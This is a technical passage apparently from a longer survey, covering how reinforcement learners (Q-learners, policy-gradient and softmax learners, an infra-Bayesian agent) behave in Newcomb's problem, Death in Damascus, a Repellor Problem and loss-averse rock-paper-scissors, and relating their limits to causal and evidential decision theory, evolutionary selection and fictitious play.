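Mandal investigates mixtures of policies as another remedy for environments that jump. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The mixture is stable if no single policy would earn more on average across the environments that the drawn policies produce. In the box example, suppose the learner is equally likely to draw "always choose red" and "choose red with probability 0.99". It would earn nothing with the first policy and $990 with the second, averaging $495. If the money stayed where it was, always choosing red or always choosing blue would average $500. The mixture is therefore within $5 of being stable, and moving 0.99 closer to 1 makes this margin as small as we like.

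This works because only the rewards depend on the policy. Mandal shows that when the policy also affects which situations follow, every mixture may remain unstable by at least a fixed amount. A weaker, local kind of stability can always be achieved to any desired precision. This local test weights possible improvements by how often the learner's current policies reach each situation, so it can miss an alternative whose benefits come in situations they rarely reach.

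## When learning ends in one-boxing

A value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy when the predictor tracks the learner's policy, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. If the predictor predicts individual actions and is accurate enough, the same learner learns to take only one box. Some other learners take one box even when the predictor tracks their policy, because they evaluate something other than single actions.

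### One learner, three predictors

Suppose an epsilon-greedy Q-learner faces Newcomb's problem many times with the small payoffs. It usually takes the action with the higher estimated value but sometimes tries the other.

An action predictor predicts what the learner will do in each round, even when the learner is exploring, and is right with probability r. The average rewards are then the evidential values of the two acts, 10r for one-boxing and 15 − 10r for two-boxing, whatever the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. The estimates therefore converge in the usual way, and the learner ends up one-boxing if r is above 75%.

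The predictor's accuracy determines how often each reward follows each action, and the learner averages those rewards without reasoning about evidence. One-boxing is also strongly ratifiable here, because if a learner that usually takes one box explores by taking both, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

A policy predictor foresees only the learner's probability x of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing then pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10x, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing.

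A preference predictor foresees which action the learner currently prefers, but not when the learner will explore. If the learner prefers one box, the opaque box is always full, so one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing to explore pays 15. If the learner prefers both boxes, the opaque box is always empty, so two-boxing pays 5 and one-boxing to explore pays nothing. Two-boxing pays more in both cases, so it is again the only stable outcome.

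| What the predictor foresees | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Where the learner can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action, with accuracy r | 10r | 15 − 10r | One box if r is above 75%, both if below |
| The policy's probability x of one-boxing | 10x | 5 + 10x | Both boxes |
| The preferred action, when that is one box | 10 | 15 | Cannot settle here |
| The preferred action, when that is both boxes | 0 | 5 | Both boxes |

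With a preference predictor, the learner may take a long time to settle. Suppose it prefers one box, its estimates are 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and its learning rate is 0.1. Seven exploratory two-boxings raise the estimate for two-boxing to 10.2, so the learner comes to prefer two boxes, and the predictor starts leaving the opaque box empty. The next two-boxing pays only 5, the estimate falls to 9.7, and the learner switches back. One more exploratory two-boxing makes it switch again.

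The learner can continue like this for many rounds, taking one box in most of them. But whenever it explores one-boxing while it prefers two-boxing, it gets nothing, and its estimate for one-boxing falls by a tenth. If several of these explorations come close together, the estimate can drop below 5, and two-boxing then looks better permanently. One-boxing can't become permanent in this way, because exploring two-boxing while preferring one-boxing would pay 15. If the learner explores less and less often, however, it may never have enough of these explorations close together, and its preference may keep switching.

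A learner can therefore benefit from being easier to predict. If it gives a policy predictor its random seed, the predictor becomes a perfect action predictor, and the learner's reward rises from 5 to 10 without any change to how it learns. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, however, revealing the seed reduces the best average reward from 6.67 to 5.

### A simulated test

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a Newcomb problem with a repeated choice and a fixed probability of correct prediction. In their story, two underwater robots that can't communicate find two leaking oil wells. Each can repair a leak or leave it. The payoffs to one robot are:

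| | Other repairs | Other does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing the result by 200 gives the small Newcomb payoffs, with repairing corresponding to one-boxing, so the threshold is also 75%.

The main learner used SARSA with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration probability of 0.1. A second learner averaged the payoffs for each action. Meyer and colleagues ran each learner 50 times for 10,000 steps and averaged the results. The SARSA learner chose to repair when the probability was high and not when it was low. Near 0.75 it chose roughly at random. The averaging learner came closer to the exact threshold.

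The randomness near the threshold is unsurprising. At a probability of 0.8, for example, repairing is only 200 better on average, but the reward for either action varies by 2,000 from one step to the next. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single reward can shift an estimate by as much as 200, which is the difference the learner has to detect.

The paper describes the varying probability as the chance that the other party cooperates, but its formulas treat it as the chance that the other party's choice matches the robot's. If the other party repaired with a fixed probability whatever the robot did, not repairing would always yield 1,000 more, and there would be no threshold. The experiment shows that ordinary learners one-box when rewards depend on an accurate forecast of each action, but it does not test a predictor that reads the learner's policy.

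In a second experiment, the same two kinds of learner played a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a fixed probability of repairing. Learners rewarded with only their own payoff learned not to repair, while those rewarded with the sum of the two robots' payoffs learned to repair. The sum is −4,000 if both repair, −5,000 if one does and −6,000 if neither does, so repairing raises it by 1,000 whatever the other robot does. Here the learners cooperated because the rewards had changed, not because they had learned to treat their choices as evidence.

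### Two gradients

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and derives a policy from the estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They estimate how the average reward changes with each parameter and move the parameters in the direction that increases the reward.

For two actions, one parameter θ is enough. Let the probability of one-boxing be

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

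so that raising θ raises x. The most common way to estimate the gradient uses the score function, which is the derivative of the logarithm of an action's probability. After taking an action and receiving reward r, the learner changes θ in proportion to r times the score of that action. The score is 1 − x for one-boxing and −x for two-boxing. A reward therefore makes the action that earned it more likely, and a larger reward has a larger effect.

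If q₁ and q₂ are the action values of one-boxing and two-boxing, the average change in θ is proportional to

x(1 − x)q₁ − (1 − x)x q₂ = x(1 − x)(q₁ − q₂)

In an ordinary problem with one situation, q₁ and q₂ do not depend on θ, and the usual gradient is exactly the derivative of the average reward. With a policy predictor they do depend on θ, because the predictor responds to x. Two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing, so the usual gradient is −5x(1 − x). But the average reward is 5 + 5x, so its full derivative with respect to θ is +5x(1 − x). Because the signs are opposite, a learner that follows the usual gradient ends up taking both boxes, while one that follows the full derivative ends up taking one.

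The usual gradient is closely related to causal deliberation. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how much it changes θ. With two actions, this means dividing the gradient by x(1 − x), so θ changes at the rate q₁ − q₂. Since x changes by x(1 − x) for each unit of θ, the result is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(q₁ − q₂)

This is the replicator rule, which in Newcomb's problem gives −5x(1 − x), the same equation as for a causal agent's credence in one-boxing. The natural gradient of the full average reward gives +5x(1 − x), the equation for an evidential agent that trusts a perfect predictor throughout deliberation.

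The two gradients do not always conflict. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, let y be the probability of going to Aleppo. Under a natural gradient, the usual rule again matches causal deliberation, and y changes at the rate y(1 − y)(10 − 15y). The full derivative gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(20 − 30y)

which is always twice as fast. Both rates are zero at y = 2/3, so both learners settle on the same mixture.

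Following the full derivative, which counts the predictor's response, changes the direction of learning in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy because the outcome can still depend on where the learner starts. In the coordination game where matching on a gives a reward of 2 and matching on b gives 1, let x be the probability of a. The average reward is 2x² + (1 − x)², which has a slope of 6x − 2. A learner that starts below x = 1/3 therefore moves toward always choosing b and gets 1 instead of 2. The usual gradient changes sign at the same point, because the difference between the action values is 3x − 1.

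### The cost of measuring the full derivative

The full derivative is harder to estimate. A learner without a model of how the predictor responds can estimate it by comparing the average rewards of two slightly different policies. With x = 0.55 and x = 0.45, for instance, the averages are 7.75 and 7.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the change of 0.1 in x gives the correct slope of 5.

Individual rewards near these policies range from 0 to 15, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. The learner would need about 1,000 rounds with each policy for the difference of 0.5 to be twice its standard error. It would need only about eight rounds of each action to detect that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, so it can learn about actions much faster than about small changes of policy.

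In this example, the learner could save time by comparing always one-boxing with always two-boxing, which yield 10 and 5 without noise. In a problem with many situations, however, large changes worth testing are harder to find, and a bad one may lead to large losses. The learner also has to wait for the environment to respond to each policy. For example, drivers need time to notice that a new kind of car always gives way, and data from before then would show only the effect of the action.

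### Stable and optimal policies

Researchers in machine learning have studied the same contrast under other names. Performative reinforcement learning grew out of performative prediction, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it later has to predict. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto a different road. As Mandal recounts, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 with two possible goals, a stable model or a performatively optimal one, which does best once its effect on the data is counted.

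In Newcomb's problem with a policy predictor, always two-boxing is performatively stable, and always one-boxing is performatively optimal. Stable policies therefore correspond to CDT-like policies, and optimal policies correspond to EDT-like policies.

Mandal shows that the gradient with the environment held fixed stops at exactly the policies that pass his local test of stability. The test measures, to a first approximation, how much the learner could gain by changing its policy if the environment did not respond. In Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability x could gain 5x. Chen and Huang apply a similar test to the full gradient, and without the bonus they add for randomness, the possible gain is 5(1 − x). A policy that takes one box 90% of the time is therefore 4.5 away from stable but only 0.5 away from optimal. Chen and Huang observe that an optimal policy must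 pass the test for the full gradient, but that being stable is neither necessary nor sufficient for being optimal.

Stability is easier to reach. Mandal uses the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its action value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of one-boxing by about 0.61, so a learner that starts at 50% one-boxing does it less than 1% of the time after ten rounds. For a suitably weighted version of Hedge, Mandal proves that the mixture of all the policies used so far approaches local stability whatever the environment does, even if its responses jump. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds.

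Chen and Huang need stronger assumptions to reach an optimal policy. Their method estimates the full gradient by comparing the rewards of nearby policies, as in the example with 0.55 and 0.45. They prove that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every situation often enough, and the bonus for random behaviour is large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The bonus prevents the search from stopping at a policy that is only locally best, as it could in the coordination game.

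The cost is that the policy is now optimal for the reward plus the bonus. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when both actions are equally likely. The best probability of one-boxing is then

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−5/λ))

This is 0.993 when λ is 1 but only 0.73 when λ is 5, and the average reward without the bonus falls from 9.97 to 8.66. A developer would want the smallest bonus that makes the search reliable, but the bonus has to be larger when the environment is more sensitive to the policy.

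Mandal also cites a 2025 policy-gradient method by Basu and colleagues that converges to an optimal policy. He notes that it too depends on conditions that his local stability result does not need. None of these methods reaches an optimal policy in every environment.

### Learners that score past choices or whole policies

A simpler way to learn is to do whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Psychologists call this the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner that learns this way in a series of Newcomblike problems ends up acting as EDT recommends. This happens because the average reward that has followed a choice approaches the expected reward conditional on that choice, which is what EDT maximizes.

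Q-learners can end up two-boxing even though they also repeat what has earned high rewards. Bell and colleagues explain that learners in earlier studies usually assigned values to whatever they chose, such as a policy, while the learner in their own model chooses a policy but assigns values to actions. Scoring actions leads to the EDT-like result when the predictor foresees the action, but the learner has to score policies to reach that result when the predictor foresees the policy.

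For example, suppose a learner chooses among eleven policies, which one-box with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It follows one policy for a block of rounds, records the average reward, then tries another. With a policy predictor, the averages range from 5 for always two-boxing to 10 for always one-boxing, so the learner settles on one-boxing. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, the best of the eleven policies goes to Aleppo with probability 0.7 and earns 6.65, just below the maximum of 6.67. Such a learner can approach optimal policies that are not ratifiable, which a value-based learner can't do if it keeps exploring.

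The number of policies quickly becomes unmanageable. With two actions, ten situations and eleven possible probabilities in each situation, there are 11¹⁰ policies, or about 26 billion. Bell and colleagues mention policy evaluation networks as a possible alternative. Such a network takes a description of a policy as input and predicts the expected reward, so the learner can estimate the value of policies it has never tried. Bell and colleagues note that this avoids the failures of value-based learning in principle, but that it remains to be seen whether it is practical.

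A learner that scores whole policies may still not settle on one-boxing. Suppose the predictor foresees the learner's usual policy but not the blocks in which the learner tries something else. If the learner usually one-boxes, it earns 10 per round, but it earns 15 per round in a trial block where it always two-boxes. It will then switch to two-boxing, as the Q-learner does with a preference predictor. To settle on one-boxing, the learner has to evaluate what the predictor tracks, including any trials the predictor can foresee.

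The result also depends on whose choices the learner studies. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that makes people like cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten does not cause infection, but suppose that 80% of people who pet kittens are infected, compared with 20% of those who do not. If petting is worth 1 and infection −10, the average outcome is −7 for people who pet kittens and −2 for people who do not. A learner that copied the choices with the best record would avoid kittens. But a learner that randomized its own choices would find that petting made it no more likely to be infected, and would learn to pet them. Records of other agents' choices can therefore lead to EDT-like behaviour even when the learner's own policy has no connection with the hidden state.

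Everitt and colleagues found that EDT has two natural extensions to agents that make several choices in a row, while CDT has only one. One version of EDT treats only the agent's next action as evidence, and the other treats its whole policy as evidence. Suppose an agent opens an opaque box today and may also take a second box, which holds 5, tomorrow. A perfect predictor has put 10 in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. Opening the opaque box today reveals nothing about tomorrow's choice. If only today's action counts as evidence, planning to leave the second box loses 5. If the whole policy counts, a plan to leave it is worth 10 and a plan to take it is worth 5. A designer who wants EDT-like behaviour must therefore decide how many of the agent's future choices to count as evidence.

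### Selection between types

Evolution can also favour one-boxing, because selection depends on how well each type of individual does over its lifetime. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, modelled a population of predictors and a population of players whose choices they predict. Predictors and players meet at random, and a predictor can observe the player's type. Players who take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities take one box, while those who ignore it take both.

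Albert and Heiner found that evolution favours players who take their predictability into account. With the small payoffs and perfect observation, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers earn 5. If x is the share of one-boxers, the replicator rule gives dx/dt = 5x(1 − x). The same rule gives −5x(1 − x) when applied to single actions under a policy predictor. The result therefore depends on whether the competitors are types, each with its own prediction, or actions that share one, and the replicator rule does not itself favour CDT or EDT.

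The result depends on predictors being able to recognize types. A player that looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes would earn 15 and spread through the population. Albert and Heiner state this condition explicitly, and they give a causal analysis to show that their conclusion does not require one-boxing to have any unusual causal influence.

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, made a more general connection between evolution and EDT. In evolutionary game theory, individuals meet in pairs and leave more offspring if they earn higher payoffs. When pairs form at random, the expected payoff of a type uses the overall share of each type in the population as its weights. But individuals may meet their own type more often than chance would suggest, for example because relatives live near each other. The correct weights are then conditional probabilities:

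Fitness(A) = Σ P(B | A) × payoff of A against B

where P(B | A) is the probability that an individual of type A meets one of type B. This has the same form as the evidential value of an act. Skyrms concluded that Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* provides the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters.

The small Newcomb payoffs can illustrate this if we treat them as a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors 5 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 15. Suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability e and otherwise meets a random member of the population, and let x be the share of cooperators. Then

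Fitness(cooperate) = 10[e + (1 − e)x]

Fitness(defect) = 5 + 10(1 − e)x

The difference is 10e − 5, so the replicator rule gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10e − 5)

Here e plays the same role as the gap in evidential deliberation, which is the difference between the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing. With random pairing, e is zero and cooperation declines as one-boxing does in causal deliberation. When e = 0.8, which corresponds to a 90% accurate predictor, cooperation grows at the rate 3x(1 − x), as one-boxing does for an evidential agent with a fixed gap. The boundary at e = 1/2 corresponds to 75% accuracy.

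This result describes which types spread, and doesn't show that cooperating is rational for an individual. A cooperator that defected once, without changing whom it met, would still gain 5. The result also depends on the correlation persisting. If defectors learned to seek out cooperators, e would fall and cooperation could start to decline.

### An infra-Bayesian agent that takes one box

Aryal and colleagues built an agent in 2026 that evaluates whole policies by calculation instead of trying them out. It is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models may not include a correct description of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and maximizes expected reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them.

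In the Newcomb experiment, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. It considers a finite list of policies, calculates the expected reward of each while taking the predictor's response into account, and draws its action from the best policy. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 1. If the policy takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is a, the average reward is

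11 − 10a + (20a − 11)p

One-boxing is therefore best when the accuracy is above 55%, and two-boxing below that. At 90%, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy and earned its reward at each level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also behaves optimally in the asymmetric Death in Damascus and the coordination game, so it can settle on a mixture when that is best.

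This agent would take one box even without the worst-case rule, because with only one hypothesis about the environment, the worst case is the same as the ordinary expected value. Any planner that knew the formula above and maximized it over policies would do the same. The experiment shows that evaluating policies leads to one-boxing when the agent knows how the predictor responds, but not that the agent could discover this response from its rewards.

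The worst-case rule has both benefits and drawbacks in the paper's other experiments. In one of them, each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward of 1 more often than the other. In a "risky" world, the option that gives the reward more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. Both agents must learn which option is which, but only the Bayesian agent, not the infra-Bayesian one, assigns a probability to being in a risky world.

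When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent thought only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophic loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Its median regret, the expected reward it lost relative to an agent that knew the true world, was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent lost more reward by guarding against the worst case, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the correct probability.

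Caution can also prevent the agent from learning. In another experiment, the first option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but these probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second option because its worst case is better, and would do so even if the first had long been rewarded more often. Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct, since an adversary could be making the first option look attractive. But in a harmless environment, the agent would miss out on reward.

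The program handles only problems with a single situation, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. It avoids the value-based learner's failure in Newcomb's problem because its designers supplied information about how the prediction would change if the policy changed, which the value-based learner lacks.

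## When learning never settles

If rewards vary continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy exists. A learner may never reach that policy, either because the learner cannot produce it or because the rewards push the learner away whenever it gets close.

### Always in the wrong city

In the symmetric Death in Damascus, where escape is worth 10, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which averages 5. An epsilon-greedy learner cannot maintain that mixture, because it nearly always goes to whichever city currently has the higher estimated value.

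Suppose the learner's estimates are 8 for Damascus and 6 for Aleppo, and its learning rate is 0.1. It stays in Damascus, where Death expects it, and usually gets nothing. After three rounds with no reward, its estimate for Damascus is 5.83, so it switches to Aleppo. Death foresees the switch, and the estimate for Aleppo drops to 5.4. The learner returns to Damascus, and both estimates keep falling as it goes back and forth. A deliberating agent that immediately becomes certain of whichever act looks better switches back and forth in the same way.

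The learner escapes Death mainly when it explores. Its average reward is 20ε(1 − ε), which is 1.8 if it explores 10% of the time and about 0.2 if it explores 1% of the time. As ε approaches zero, so does the reward.

Over many rounds the learner goes to each city about half the time, as the ratifiable policy does. But Death can nearly always predict the learner's destination from its policy, whereas the ratifiable policy leaves Death uncertain about every trip.

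### Cooling slowly enough

A softmax learner can mix because its probabilities change smoothly with its estimates. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. A softmax learner at temperature τ does this when its estimate for Aleppo is τ ln 2 higher than its estimate for Damascus. This difference shrinks to zero as the temperature falls, so the learner can approach 2/3 without storing its probabilities separately, although its two estimates become equal in the limit.

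At a fixed temperature, the learner can only come close to going to Aleppo with probability 2/3. If its estimates are accurate, the probability is 0.57 at a temperature of 5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.66 at 0.1. Bell and colleagues used the asymmetric problem in their experiments because its answer of 2/3 is easy to tell apart from the even split that any softmax learner produces at high temperatures.

They set the temperature in round n to n^(−a), so a larger a means faster cooling, and ran the learner for 5,000 rounds per run. They did 20,000 runs for each multiple of 0.025 that they used for a, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.50 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. That estimate would be about 6.67 at the ratifiable mixture and about 5 if the learner always went to Aleppo.

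The learner reliably reached the mixture when cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at a = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues found in repeated experiments. They do not think it is an artefact, but they do not explain it. The kink may be related to the error in an average of n independent rewards, which shrinks as n^(−0.5), but the learner's rewards are not independent because they depend on its changing policy.

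Slow cooling helps because it gives the learner time to correct estimates distorted by bad luck. Suppose that after 100 rounds the estimates are 5 for Aleppo and 4 for Damascus. If a is 0.3, the temperature is 0.25 and the learner still tries Damascus about once in 55 rounds. Death now expects the learner in Aleppo, so a trip to Damascus almost certainly earns 10. If the estimate of 4 was an average of five visits, this trip raises it to 5. If a is 0.8, the temperature is only 0.025 and the chance of trying Damascus is less than one in 10¹⁷, so the learner goes to Aleppo indefinitely and earns 5.

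Even slow cooling of this kind can fail. If the learner's estimate for Damascus stays d below its estimate for Aleppo, the chance of trying Damascus falls roughly as e^(−d n^a). The sum of these chances is finite for any positive a, so the learner may stop exploring before it has corrected its mistake. If the temperature instead falls as 1/ln n, suitably scaled, the learner never stops exploring.

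### A ratifiable policy that repels learners

Slow cooling is no help in the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues designed so that a softmax learner cannot settle. It has three actions, taken with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. The expected reward of the first action is

x₂ + 8,788 x₁ (x₁ − 1/4)(x₂ − 1/4)(x₃ − 1/4)

where the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The rewards of the other two actions follow the same pattern, with x₃ and then x₁ as the first term.

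The only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. It is also the optimal policy, with an average reward of about 2.03. Any policy that gives some action a probability below 1/4 earns at most 1/3 on average.

Near the even mixture, however, the large second term adds most to the reward of whichever action is already most likely. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner takes the first action more often, which increases its advantage. Once any probability drops below 1/4, the second term disappears and the learner begins to circle. For example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the third action has an expected reward of 0.6 and the others 0.2. When the learner favours the third action, the second becomes best, and after that the first.

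Bell and colleagues proved that the policy converges with probability zero. Their theorem covers learners that keep exploring, use the same learning rate for every action, and become ever more sensitive to small differences between their estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls to zero.

A limit policy would have to be ratifiable, so the proof only needs to rule out the even mixture. For the policy to approach it, the learner's three estimates would have to become equal, so the sum of the differences between them would have to shrink to zero. Suppose the policy is very close to even, and the probabilities of the most and least likely actions differ by a small amount h. The most likely action then earns at least 3h more than the least likely one. The other two pairs of actions can each reduce the sum by at most h, so the expected push toward larger differences is at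 least h. Averaging in new rewards also pulls the estimates together, but this pull is proportional to the differences between them, which are much smaller than h at low temperatures. The differences therefore tend to grow. Random variation in the rewards prevents the learner from staying exactly at the even mixture.

The rewards in this problem are continuous, so the failure has nothing to do with sudden jumps.

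### Rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspected that learners also fail to settle in a simpler game. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent draws its move from the same policy as the learner. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If it plays the three moves with probabilities r, p and s, its average reward is

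−9(rp + ps + sr)

The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the worst, averaging −3. Always playing rock earns 0, the best possible average, because every round is a draw. But paper would then win every round, so always playing rock is not ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues ran an epsilon-greedy learner five times with ε fixed at 0.01. It estimated each move's value by that move's average past reward. The learner preferred one move for a while, then another, and these periods grew longer. They also ran a softmax learner five times with a temperature of 1/log t in round t, and its probability of playing rock did not appear to settle either. They conjectured that slowly cooling softmax learners do not converge to a policy in this game, and that the epsilon-greedy learner's long-run frequencies do not converge. They could not prove either conjecture, and no proof appears to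 have been published since.

The closest proved result concerns fictitious play, a model of learning in which each player assumes that opponents will follow the average of their past play and chooses the best response. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies a large population whose members meet at random and learn this way. Its results cover games like rock-paper-scissors, in which the best responses form a single cycle and a draw pays 0. If the mixed equilibrium has a negative payoff, it is unstable, and from almost every starting point the players' beliefs approach a repeating cycle. With a win of 1 and a loss of 10, the equilibrium payoff is −3, so the result applies.

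The cycle slows down because each run of the same move is ten times as long as the one before it. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss earns −10, and past play consists of 100 rocks, 10 scissors and 1 paper. Against this record, rock would have earned 10 − 10 = 0 and paper 100 − 100 = 0, so the players are about to switch from rock to paper. They then play paper 999 times, until the record shows 1,000 papers and scissors has caught up. After that they play scissors 9,990 times. When each run ends, it makes up about 90% of all play, so the averages never settle.

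This does not prove the conjectures of Bell and colleagues, because their learner gets its estimates differently. A player in fictitious play knows the payoffs and can work out what every move would have earned, but their learner updates its estimate for a move only when it plays that move. Its estimate for paper therefore combines rewards of about 1 from exploring while it preferred rock, about 0 from playing paper while it preferred paper, and about −10 from exploring while it preferred scissors.

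Causal deliberation with a perfect predictor also fails to settle under these payoffs, because dividing them by ten gives the three-act problem that illustrated structural stability earlier, with b = 0.1.

A learner can do better by cycling than by settling at equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues showed that if players give more weight to recent experience, their average payoff along the cycle is close to zero, while the equilibrium payoff is negative. The epsilon-greedy learner benefits in the same way. At ε = 0.01, it averages about −0.09 whichever move it currently prefers, compared with −3 for the ratifiable policy.

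### Shapley's cycle and the games that converge

Mathematicians once conjectured that average behaviour in fictitious play always converges to an equilibrium. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample. In his game, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets a point for matching the second. The second gets a point for choosing the number one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1.

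If both start with 1, the second player eventually switches to 3, and the first follows. The second then moves to 2, the first follows again, and play continues through a cycle of six combinations. Shapley showed that the runs lengthen exponentially, and in this example each is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the last. By the time it ends, each run therefore makes up nearly a third of all play so far, which is enough to keep the averages moving. They do not approach the only equilibrium, in which both players choose all three numbers equally often.

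Shapley thought that a failure of this kind needed at least three options for each player and a mixture of cooperation and competition. Julia Robinson had proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game, and Koichi Miyasawa proved the same in 1961 for two-player games with two options each. Ulrich Berger later extended Miyasawa's result to games in which only one player is limited to two options, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026). *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* shows that in non-zero-sum games, the process generally cannot converge in cycles to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two options.

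Guaranteed convergence may still be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of fictitious play in zero-sum games shrinks as 1/√t, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their example, with n options and an unfavourable way of breaking ties, the error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). With ten options, halving it would take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

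These guarantees also offer little protection against a predictor that sees the current policy. In fictitious play, each player chooses a definite action in every round, and only the average over rounds approaches the mixture. The opponent responds to that average, but Death responds to what the learner is about to do, so the learner in the symmetric Death in Damascus gains nothing from visiting the cities equally often.

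Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a repeating cycle of choices is stable, meaning it survives small disturbances, under a continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator rule. They also gave an efficient test for stability. If the only move that benefits any player, at each point in a cycle, is the one to the next combination of choices in it, the cycle is stable whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Shapley's game has such a cycle. Replacing one learning rule with another may therefore leave the cycle in place.

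### What long-run frequencies are possible

A learner whose policy never converges may still take each action a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues proved three theorems about these shares for problems with a single situation and learners whose exploration falls to zero. At any moment, such a learner is nearly certain to take one particular action, so the relevant rewards are those each action would earn when the policy is nearly certain to take a given action.

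If the frequencies converge, they must satisfy the following conditions:

- All the actions with a positive long-run frequency pay the same when the learner always takes them. Otherwise the learner would stop returning to the worse ones.
- If several actions have positive frequencies, then for each of them some other action pays at least as much when the learner explores it. Otherwise the learner could stay with the first action forever.
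- Suppose the learner keeps trying an action whose frequency is zero, nearly always while it prefers one of the frequent actions. Then either the rare action pays no more than the frequent actions' common value under at least one of those preferences, or it pays less than that value when the learner always takes it.

Bell and colleagues do not apply these theorems to the asymmetric Death in Damascus, but we can. Always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always staying gives 0, so by the first condition the two cities cannot both have positive frequencies. The third condition rules out staying almost always, because Aleppo would give 10 to a learner that explored it and 5 to one that always went there, both more than the 0 from staying. Going to Aleppo almost always is not ruled out, because although Damascus gives 10 when the learner explores it, it gives 0 once the learner prefers it.

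If the action frequencies converge, an epsilon-greedy learner that keeps exploring, but ever more rarely, goes to Aleppo almost always and earns about 5, while the ratifiable mixture would earn 6.67. The learner's policy still never converges. Each exploratory trip to Damascus yields about 10 and raises the learner's estimate of Damascus's value. When that estimate passes 5, the learner prefers Damascus, gets nothing there, and soon returns to Aleppo. The average payoff from Damascus stays near 5, so there is roughly one such wasted trip for every exploratory one, and both kinds become rare as exploration declines.

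The same reasoning gives different results in other problems where the predictor foresees the policy:

| Problem | Possible long-run behaviour | Average reward | Reward of the ratifiable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Death in Damascus | Both cities, each with positive frequency | 0 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo almost always | 5 | 6.67 |
| Newcomb's problem | One box almost always | 10 | 5 |
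| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes almost always | 5 | 5 |

In Newcomb's problem, a learner may therefore do better by never settling if it keeps returning to one-boxing, which can happen with a preference predictor. The theorems do not guarantee this, since they also allow the learner to end up taking both boxes.

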